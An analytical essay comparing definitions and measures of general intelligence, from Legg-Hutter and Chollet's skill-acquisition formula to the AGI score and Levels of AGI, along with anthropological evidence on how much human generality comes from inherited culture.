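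Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a test of universal intelligence could sample environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

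José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test showed that something similar was possible for simple puzzles. It replaced algorithmic complexity with a version that is computable because it also counts running time. In some questions, the test-taker has to find the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d.

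Chollet concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, with a fixed and small number of examples. The most intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience to reach a set level of skill. His ARC puzzles follow this plan, which avoids calculating the formula but works only for systems whose priors are similar. A language model trained on much of the internet has very different priors from a person's.

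### Choosing the tasks and counting the priors

Any score also depends on which tasks count. Chollet takes human concerns as his standard, and thinks it makes no sense to measure intelligence without specifying a range of tasks. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When psychologists ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A test with many longest-route puzzles would make humans look much less intelligent.

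The formula also averages over the tasks in the scope, so a system doesn't score higher just because it can learn more kinds of task. A specialist judged only on its speciality could beat a broad learner judged on everything, so Chollet requires that the systems being compared share a scope. Even then, the score measures how efficiently a system learns the tasks in that scope, and how general the system is depends on how broad the scope was.

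Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human preferences by including every computable environment, but they still had to choose the weights. These depend on program length, which varies with the idealised computer that runs the program. They acknowledge that changing this computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple computers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, it is hard to justify letting the simplest environments dominate an agent's score, since the environments where people want to use AI are rarely simple.

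Priors are even harder to count for humans, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet's formula doesn't count this trial and error as training, because it measures priors by the relevant information in the system at the start, regardless of how much effort it took to put it there. Chollet expects the amount in humans to be modest, because evolution can encode in genes only what affects survival and stays stable for a very long time. He thinks people share most of this information with other primates. It includes basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space.

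The same rule applies to a language model. If measurement starts when the model is first given a task, everything it retained from its training text counts as priors. If measurement starts before training, the relevant text counts as experience. For a person measured from birth, what evolution provided counts as priors and childhood counts as experience. Comparing a newborn with a trained model would give very different results from comparing an adult with an untrained one, and the formula doesn't determine which comparison is fair.

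Chollet also wants to exempt priors that are good ways of learning, such as a tendency to look for causes, which people may be born with. He says that these *are* intelligence and shouldn't count against it. But his formula counts anything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution, including ways of learning. He admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation, for instance, could be knowledge about space or a method of learning about places.

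### Computing power

Neither formula accounts for how much computation a system uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller. Their formula does reflect how quickly an agent learns from data, because slow learning loses reward. But an agent can test a billion possibilities internally between moves without losing reward.

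In 2019, Chollet considered the efficient use of information the most useful thing to study. He suggested that others might add computing, time, energy or risk, depending on their purposes. Leaving these out affects what counts as figuring something out. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a procedure that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation, although no computer could ever finish running the procedure. By Chollet's definition of priors, a system with both already has nearly all the information in perfect play. But it lacks a way to find good moves in a reasonable time, which is most of what a chess player has to learn.

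A similar problem arises when a system receives the finished solution during training. It gets all the missing information at once, so its priors and experience add up to about 1. An ideal learner that works out the solution from examples has the same total. The two systems differ in how much thinking they did, which the formula doesn't measure.

Counting running time, as the C-Test does, would deal with part of this. *A Matter of Time* (2026) goes further and divides the gain in competence by the total data, energy, development and time used. Because the paper deals with living things, it also multiplies the result by a measure of how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. But adding these resources together requires deciding how much energy counts as equal to an hour or a training example, and a different choice could change the ranking.

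*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey presents this as support for Chollet's definition. But the survey compares costs, and his formula counts only information, so the finding is better evidence that the formula needs another term.

### Is efficient learning enough?

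Someone who learns quickly but never becomes good at anything seems a poor example of intelligence. Chollet's formula partly allows for this, because a curriculum counts only if it brings the system up to the required skill, so a fast learner who never reaches that level scores zero on the task. He also says it is meaningless to compare the efficiency of systems that reach vastly different levels of skill.

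Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares six definitions and raises two objections to Chollet's. In Chen's first example, Student A learns faster until both students know 90 per cent of the material, and Student B learns faster after that. Chollet's definition ranks them once someone sets a threshold, but a low threshold may favour A and a high one B. Chen also objects that the definition would rate children as more intelligent than adults, since research he cites found that children learn better. A young child cannot learn many adult tasks and would score zero on them. On tasks that both can learn, however, the adult's knowledge counts as priors, so the child could well score higher. That result is less strange if intelligence means something like fluid ability, which peaks near age 20.

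Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. This is nearly the opposite of Chollet's view. He divides by experience because unlimited data can hide how poorly a system learns.

A more basic disagreement is over whether intelligence requires learning at all. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) imagines a language model that reliably answers a certain kind of problem, and whose owner then freezes it so that it can no longer learn. Under that paper's definition, the model is still intelligent within its field, and Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills is a separate dimension of intelligence. Chollet would call the frozen model a skill program and look for intelligence in whatever produced it. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and reporting separate figures for present skill and efficiency in acquiring more would preserve more information than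 arguing over which to call intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares five families of definition by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Skill acquisition gets the highest of three possible marks for testability, generality and its standard of comparison, and the middle mark for its treatment of autonomy and its stability over time. One person gave all the marks, and nobody has yet checked them independently. The testability mark applies to Chollet's puzzles rather than his formula, which can't be calculated. The main criticism Aguilera Briones reports is that such puzzles may only measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a system that fails them probably has a real gap in its abilities.

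## Could a large enough stock of skills amount to general intelligence?

A program that already contains the whole solution to a task scores about zero on Chollet's formula, however well it performs. But that may not matter to its users. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein wants an accurate prediction, whether the system learned the method this morning or years ago. A system that could do nearly everything people asked of it might reasonably count as generally intelligent, even if it never learned anything new.

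One argument that a large enough stock of skills could amount to general intelligence is that most work is repetitive. An accountant's hundredth tax return differs from the ninety-ninth only in its numbers and perhaps one unusual deduction. Most leases, school timetables and stock-control programs closely resemble earlier ones, and a language model's training data includes many such documents. Work like this rarely requires the ability to learn from scratch.

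A stock of skills can also include general methods of reasoning, such as checking an answer in a second way, which help with tasks unlike any the system has met. The commenter who answered Byrnes suspected that figuring things out consists entirely of using such methods. If so, a large enough stock already contains the ability Byrnes wanted.

Skills can also combine to cover tasks that none of them covers alone. A question about the cost of a new chemical process might be new to a chemist and to an accountant, but fairly routine for someone trained in both fields. As a system gains skills, fewer tasks are very different from everything it can already do, so it has less to figure out.

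### The knowledge principle and Cyc

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defended a version of this view in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first presented in 1987. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that gave advice in fields such as medicine by applying rules from human specialists. Some performed very well with quite simple reasoning methods, which suggested that their success came mainly from the rules. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum's "knowledge principle", a program can perform a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world it operates in.

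Expert systems failed badly outside their fields. Lenat joked that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles if given a description of a rusty car. He and Feigenbaum therefore added a "breadth hypothesis". In an unexpected situation, a program should fall back on more general knowledge or look for an analogy in a distant field, and it can do neither if it has only specialist knowledge. On this view, a system handles new situations mainly by drawing on a larger stock of existing knowledge.

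Lenat had begun building such a system, Cyc, in 1984. His staff wrote down common sense by hand in a formal logical language, including facts so obvious that encyclopedias omit them, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. In the mid-1980s he estimated the job would take about 350 person-years. He and Feigenbaum saw this stock of knowledge partly as a means to learning, because they expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, and later by making its own discoveries.

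Cyc never learned to do this on the scale they had hoped. By the late 2010s it contained more than 20 million rules and other statements, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to produce, and businesses used it for some specialised purposes. But it was nowhere near general intelligence. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes an early version's failure to understand a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the razor as part of Fred, so it asked whether he was still a person while he was shaving. A programmer could easily add that holding a thing doesn't make it part of you, but the next story might need another fact that nobody had thought to write down.

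Language models make this record less damaging to the knowledge principle. They have absorbed far more than Lenat's staff could write, and they are useful for a much wider range of tasks. Cyc's trouble may therefore have been how it got its knowledge, rather than the idea that enough knowledge would produce broad competence. But language models got their knowledge by learning during training, so their success shows only that a system might be able to stop learning at some point, not that broad competence can be built without learning.

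### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require a system to learn anything after its release. It also doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

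Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, object to defining general intelligence by economic value because some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A capable system might also earn nothing because the law forbids its use. They examined nine definitions, including OpenAI's, and concluded that a good one should refer to what a system can do, without requiring it to think or understand as people do. Shane Legg, a co-author, has a formula for universal intelligence that gives the same score to a learner and to a complete table of its responses.

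Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The table gives their levels for general systems. The upper thresholds are taken from the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
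| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

The percentiles compare an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. This is a demanding standard. Most adults can't program, so an AI that programs better than 95 per cent of all adults may still be worse than the median programmer. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. The models were already competent at short essays and simple code, but not at most other tasks.

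A fixed stock of skills would not fully satisfy even this definition. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks a general system must be able to do, and call it a key prerequisite for generality. They also suggest that a system with this ability may reach the next level faster. Byrnes would go further, since he regards the ability to work out new things as what makes a system general.

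### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human mental ability into broad abilities, each with narrower ones beneath it. The paper's AGI score is out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities.

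| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
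| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding other people's states of mind, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point. Adaptation requires the test-taker to work out an unstated sorting rule after hearing only whether each answer was right. Evaluators choose suitable tests instead of using a fixed set of questions, and they judge whether the AI can do each kind of task, so their scores may differ.

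The tests of long-term memory storage measure whether a system remembers what it learned on an earlier occasion. For example, it may have to prepare a balance sheet in the format it discussed with the user earlier in the week, or name someone it met yesterday. Neither model scored any points. This accounts for ten of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks, more than any other ability does.

Hendrycks and colleagues include memory storage in their score and describe it as the ability to learn continually. A system with a fixed stock of skills therefore can't reach 100, but it could reach 90. They warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

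These numbers could still support the view that general intelligence is stored competence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats general knowledge on this scale as crystallised intelligence and on-the-spot reasoning as fluid intelligence. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the knowledge score rose only from 8 to 9, while the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7. Developers had by then trained models to work through problems step by step before answering. If that training explains much of the gain, much of what looks like fluid intelligence may be a general method stored in the weights.

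These scores are also old. In August 2026, the project's website still listed Hendrycks and colleagues' results for only these two models, although developers had released much stronger ones.

Definitions that measure performance can classify the same system differently. Aguilera Briones considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition that counts such tasks, but not under the levels of AGI or the AGI score. The result was unclear under a definition based on economic value, because there was no evidence that AI could replace workers.

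### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A simple total allows a system to compensate for a complete lack of one ability by being good at others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that allow less compensation. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities, each out of 100, then

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Three imaginary systems, each with two abilities, show the effect.

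| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. The 58 is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the AGI paper.

The exact numbers mean little, because they depend heavily on the size of a score too small for anyone to measure. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 16 if that number is a millionth of full marks. It would be about 10 if the number were a hundred times smaller, and about 39 if GPT-5 had earned 1 per cent on memory storage instead of zero. Raising memory storage to 30 per cent, as Fourati does for an imaginary successor, would lift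 the geometric mean to about 55, although the ordinary average would rise by only three points.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, and Fourati also argues that 24 is closer to these results than 58 is. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a different substitute for zero would have changed how closely they match.

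Whether a weakness should lower the score this much depends on the ability. A deaf person with full marks on everything except auditory processing would average 90, but would have a geometric mean of 25 by Fourati's method, or 0 without the substitute. Nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. Memory storage is harder to do without. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. He scored above average on an intelligence test but needed care for the rest of his life. One can reasonably call him intelligent and still doubt that an AI with the same impairment could do most jobs.

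### Do human tests show the same abilities in AI?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because they know how people come to do well on it. Someone with a large vocabulary has usually picked up most of it from a modest amount of reading and conversation, so a high vocabulary score is evidence that they learn well. The same score is much weaker evidence for a language model, which has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

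Memory tests have a similar problem. A person who retells yesterday's story must have stored it overnight. An AI system may retell it because the software around the model saved the text and put it back into the context, so the model only had to read it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think relying on very long contexts takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

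People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. A single common factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 19 language models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. In an earlier study of 591 models and 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent.

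There is a simpler explanation for these results than language models having even more general intelligence than people. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything because developers give them more data and computing power, and many of them learn from much the same text. Similarly, in a group of children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary rise together because older children are both taller and better read. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their results were better evidence of "achievement", similar to crystallised intelligence, than of intelligence. Krakauer also found that on four of the tests the common factor weakened from 92 per cent to 64 per cent after models trained specially for reasoning appeared, but the later group contained only four models, so this may be chance.

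*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes three uses of a score: recording how a system did on certain questions, indicating an underlying ability, and predicting performance elsewhere. Each use needs its own evidence from AI systems, and getting the same score every time shows only that the score is stable. This weakens the case for stored competence less than it may seem to, because an employer who wants to know whether an AI can process insurance claims can test it on insurance claims without deciding which human ability it is using. The difficulty arises when someone uses the result to predict how the system will do at work it hasn't been tested on.

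Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to make such predictions more reliable by proposing private questions, so that a model can't have seen the answers, and by giving human volunteers the same instructions and tools as the model. The choice of tools affects what a test measures. If an AI may search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Their list of ten faculties includes learning, with separate entries for learning by practice, by watching others and from reward. But they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking. The abilities that are easiest to test are often the ones that a large stock of knowledge helps with most.

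### Rare tasks and a changing world

The case for stored competence also depends on how many tasks are rare. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the tenth most common comes up a tenth as often as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. English words roughly follow this pattern, though it isn't clear that tasks at work do.

| Kinds of task that the system knows, most common first | Share of incoming tasks it can do |
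|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Covering another 16 percentage points of all work requires ten times as many skills. The last 16 points come from 900,000 kinds of task, each so rare that there would probably be few examples to learn from. If common tasks made up a larger share of all work, a limited stock of skills would cover much more of it.

Whole jobs are harder to cover than single tasks, because a system that knows how to do nearly every step can still often get stuck. If a job has 20 steps and a system has an independent 95 per cent chance of knowing how to do each one, it has only a 36 per cent chance of knowing how to do them all. At 99 per cent per step, this rises to 82 per cent.

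A defender of stored competence could reply that most rare tasks are unusual combinations of common ones. Very few people have written a lease for a lighthouse, but anyone who knows about leases and has read about lighthouses could probably write one. A system would then need far fewer separate skills, but it would have to combine them correctly in new situations, which is a modest form of figuring things out. The AGI score can't show how well a system does this for specialised work, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how and test abilities that educated people commonly have.

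A fixed stock also goes out of date. The AGI score's general knowledge test includes a question about who is president of the United States, and a correct answer stored in a model's weights may be wrong after the next election. But the rules of algebra don't change, and most methods of writing a clear letter or finding a fault in a program will still work in ten years. A model can find many recent facts by searching the internet, and developers can train a new model on recent text every few months. These updates may be enough for work that changes slowly.

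Retraining on public text won't teach a model what it needs to know about a particular workplace, such as which supplier always delivers late or how the finance department decided last week to present its accounts. A new employee learns such things on the job and remembers them. A search tool can find them only if someone has written them down and given the system access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a future system might have a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to its experiences. Its stock of skills would then grow with use, as Sutskever wanted for his 15-year-old.

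## How much of human generality comes from inherited knowledge?

People learn most of their skills from others, as a new employee learns most of a job from colleagues. This makes humans an awkward example for both sides of the dispute over AGI. Each person has figured out very few of the things humanity has, which is a difficulty for the view that general intelligence is figuring out how to do things. The view that it is knowing how to do things has to account for the fact that everyone learns their share of humanity's many skills from scratch.

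### Two accounts of human generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes human generality to the brain. In his 2007 MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*, he describes early humans as soft animals without claws, armour or venom, which nobody would have expected to reach the Moon or manipulate DNA. He infers that a single power lies behind all such achievements: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". He admits that scientists can't yet explain exactly how the trick works. On this account, a person is a general learning algorithm applied to whatever data it receives, so a child born 70,000 years ago could have become a rocket engineer if raised among people who taught engineering.

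In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes discusses what kind of brain this would require. Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, thinks the brain is a "universal learning machine" that learns language, physics and everything else with one powerful method, while others think these abilities evolved separately. Byrnes considers Cannell's view a good starting point for the cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure although its parts handle tasks as different as seeing and talking. But he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small components that genes specify. If he is right, people can learn many kinds of things, but this doesn't explain how they come to have so much to learn.

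The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people are general because they grow up with a broad culture, and that without it they solve problems rather badly. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. To survive, they would need clothes made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They would also have to sew waterproof boots with a needle that makes holes narrower than the thread, build a snow house, carve a stone lamp that burns seal fat, and find seals' breathing holes under the snow. The Inuit who lived there could do all this, but Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work it out alone.

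Henrich's account also requires a good learner, especially one who is good at learning from other people. Such a learner can acquire skills while figuring out very little.

### Comparing children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans are better than apes at everything or mainly at dealing with other people. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution after watching a person demonstrate it.

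| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and their largest lead was in learning by watching. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that these skills make the rest of human intelligence possible.

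The chimpanzees and children scored equally on causality overall but differed widely on individual tasks. Among the chimpanzees, 74 per cent succeeded in using a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 per cent of the children. But the children did better on all three tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting, such as inferring from a noise which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would be closer to Yudkowsky's single trick.

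The physical tasks may also be too crude to reveal differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. If the tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, they might also fail to detect a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

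Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had many years to grow. Children later far surpass chimpanzees in arithmetic and toolmaking, but a test at two and a half can't show how much of that progress comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain. The apes had grown up in close contact with humans and still learned little by watching them, so living near a rich culture is not enough to learn from it.

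### Explorers and lost kayaks

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage and became trapped in the ice at King William Island. It had two ships, a large library and food for three years. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where, as Boyd points out in *Culture*, the Central Inuit had raised their children for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik people to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

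In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath describe a similar disaster in Australia. In 1860 Robert Burke, William Wills and two companions set out to cross the continent from south to north. One companion died on the way back, and the other three men ran out of food. They saw Aboriginal people making bread from nardoo, a fern whose spores are toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers made the bread too, but didn't know how to prepare the spores. They grew weaker although they seemed to be eating enough, and Burke and Wills died. The last man, John King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in.

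These men had the same kind of brain as the locals and strong reasons to use it, so their deaths are good evidence that intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge. The deaths are weaker evidence about what people could work out with more time and better health. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and there were over a hundred of them to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. People also remember expeditions that ended in disaster better than those that struggled but survived.

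The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, most knowledgeable members. For about 40 years afterwards the survivors had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the usual kind, although they remembered that such things existed. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Boyd and colleagues infer that the tools would have been useful all along and that nobody had managed to reinvent them. The episode also suggests that what people know depends on who is there to teach them, a factor that has only a small role in Cattell's investment theory.

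### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

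The wheel's speed depends on two things. It turns more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if they are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass begins high up. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The first students in the chains reached an average of 123.6 metres per hour on their last attempt and the fifth reached 145.7, not far below the maximum of about 154. Average scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.6 out of ten to 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about only one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, apparently because they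 mostly tried designs that fitted the theory.

The experiment shows that a chain of students can improve a wheel even though later members do no better on a test of understanding. But the students weren't necessarily working blindly, since even the early ones tended to place the centre of mass in a sensible position, which narrowed the search. Derex and colleagues also didn't compare the chains with single students who made all 25 attempts themselves, so it is unclear how much passing information along the chain contributed beyond the extra practice.

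*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, but this time the participants' written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test is flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also cite an earlier version of the experiment in Lyon, by François Osiurak and colleagues, which found that technical reasoning matters for this kind of progress. However, the better theories in Gothenburg may have been a result of the faster wheels rather than the cause, since someone who has inherited a fast wheel can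 describe a good design more easily.

### Did somebody have to work it all out?

One reply to Henrich is that culture has to come from somewhere. Somebody made the first kayak, and others improved it. If they did so by reasoning, then inherited knowledge is just the result of earlier figuring out, and Yudkowsky's trick is still the source of it all. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker similarly think that people invent tools by reasoning about cause and effect, and that learning from others lets many people use each invention without repeating the work behind it.

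People can invent some things without a teacher. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours* reports that children devise on their own the kinds of tool use seen in wild apes. In an experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people with nobody to learn from made baskets and improved them over several attempts, apparently by reasoning about what would work. But these are simple tools, and the dispute is mostly about complicated ones.

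A mathematical result gives the reply some support. Henrich and McElreath explain a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which some individuals find out for themselves what works and others imitate. Suppose that behaviour suited to the current environment earns 10 points and that anyone who discovers it loses 3 points in doing so, leaving 7. Imitators lose no points, and while they are rare, they mostly copy discoverers. They might be right 95 per cent of the time and average 9.5 points, so imitation spreads. But imitators then increasingly copy each other, and as the environment changes, more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation stops spreading once imitators are right only 70 per cent of the time, because they then average 7 points too, and the population is no better off than when nobody imitated.

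Imitation can therefore explain human success only if it does more than save effort. It can help if people imitate only when finding something out for themselves is difficult, or if it lets improvements build up beyond what one person could invent. In either case, some people must keep testing things for themselves.

The counter-reply is that testing doesn't require understanding. Suppose a bow has ten features, each either right or wrong. Someone who guesses all ten at once gets them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. Someone who changes one at a time, and keeps the change only if the arrow flies farther, needs at most ten tests. Several generations could share the tests without anyone knowing why the changes worked. People can even skip the tests and copy everything about the best archer's bow, including features that make no difference.

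Some useful customs do seem to have developed like this. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give other reasons for doing so. Other organisms build complicated things with even less understanding. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms with no cultural learning and little intelligence.

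Inventions often combine reasoning and luck. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to stop his kayak from veering off course while he aimed a gun. He tried trailing a line behind it, then attached a wooden plate like the rudder of a European ship, but the plate was noisy and kept coming loose. The crucial improvement came by accident. Younger hunters made crude copies of the plate and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where the copies worked. Over the next 50 years other hunters refined this design into the modern kayak keel.

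The bow example assumes that each change helps by itself and that failed attempts do little harm. When several parts work only in combination, changing one at a time can bring no improvement. Understanding also matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who have lost their usual materials will often need to know why a technique worked before they can adapt it. Engineers could not have put people on the Moon by altering rockets at random and launching crews in them. They had to calculate in advance, although they used inherited mathematics, and several of their leaders had already built missiles in wartime Germany. In Byrnes's example, von Neumann also starts each project with a library.

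### A system trained on what humans have written

None of these studies involved AI, so they support only cautious inferences about it. A language model is trained on a great deal of written human culture but did not grow up among people. If Yudkowsky is right about humans, the text is just data, and what matters is how good a learner the training produces. A good learner should be able to go well beyond what people have written, while a poor one would gain knowledge from more text but still fail where the text didn't help.

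Henrich's account gives more reason to expect broad ability from the text itself, because it holds that access to accumulated knowledge made humans general. But a model would lack whatever people pass on without writing it down, which may include how to judge sea ice by its colour and texture. An AI that only imitated would also rely on others to notice when the world had changed, like the imitators in Rogers's model. To add to the culture, it would have to try new things, find out which worked, and keep those. Henrich's account doesn't imply that only humans can do this, but it does suggest that an AI would get beyond human knowledge sooner in programming, where a test may take seconds, than in medicine, where a trial may take years.

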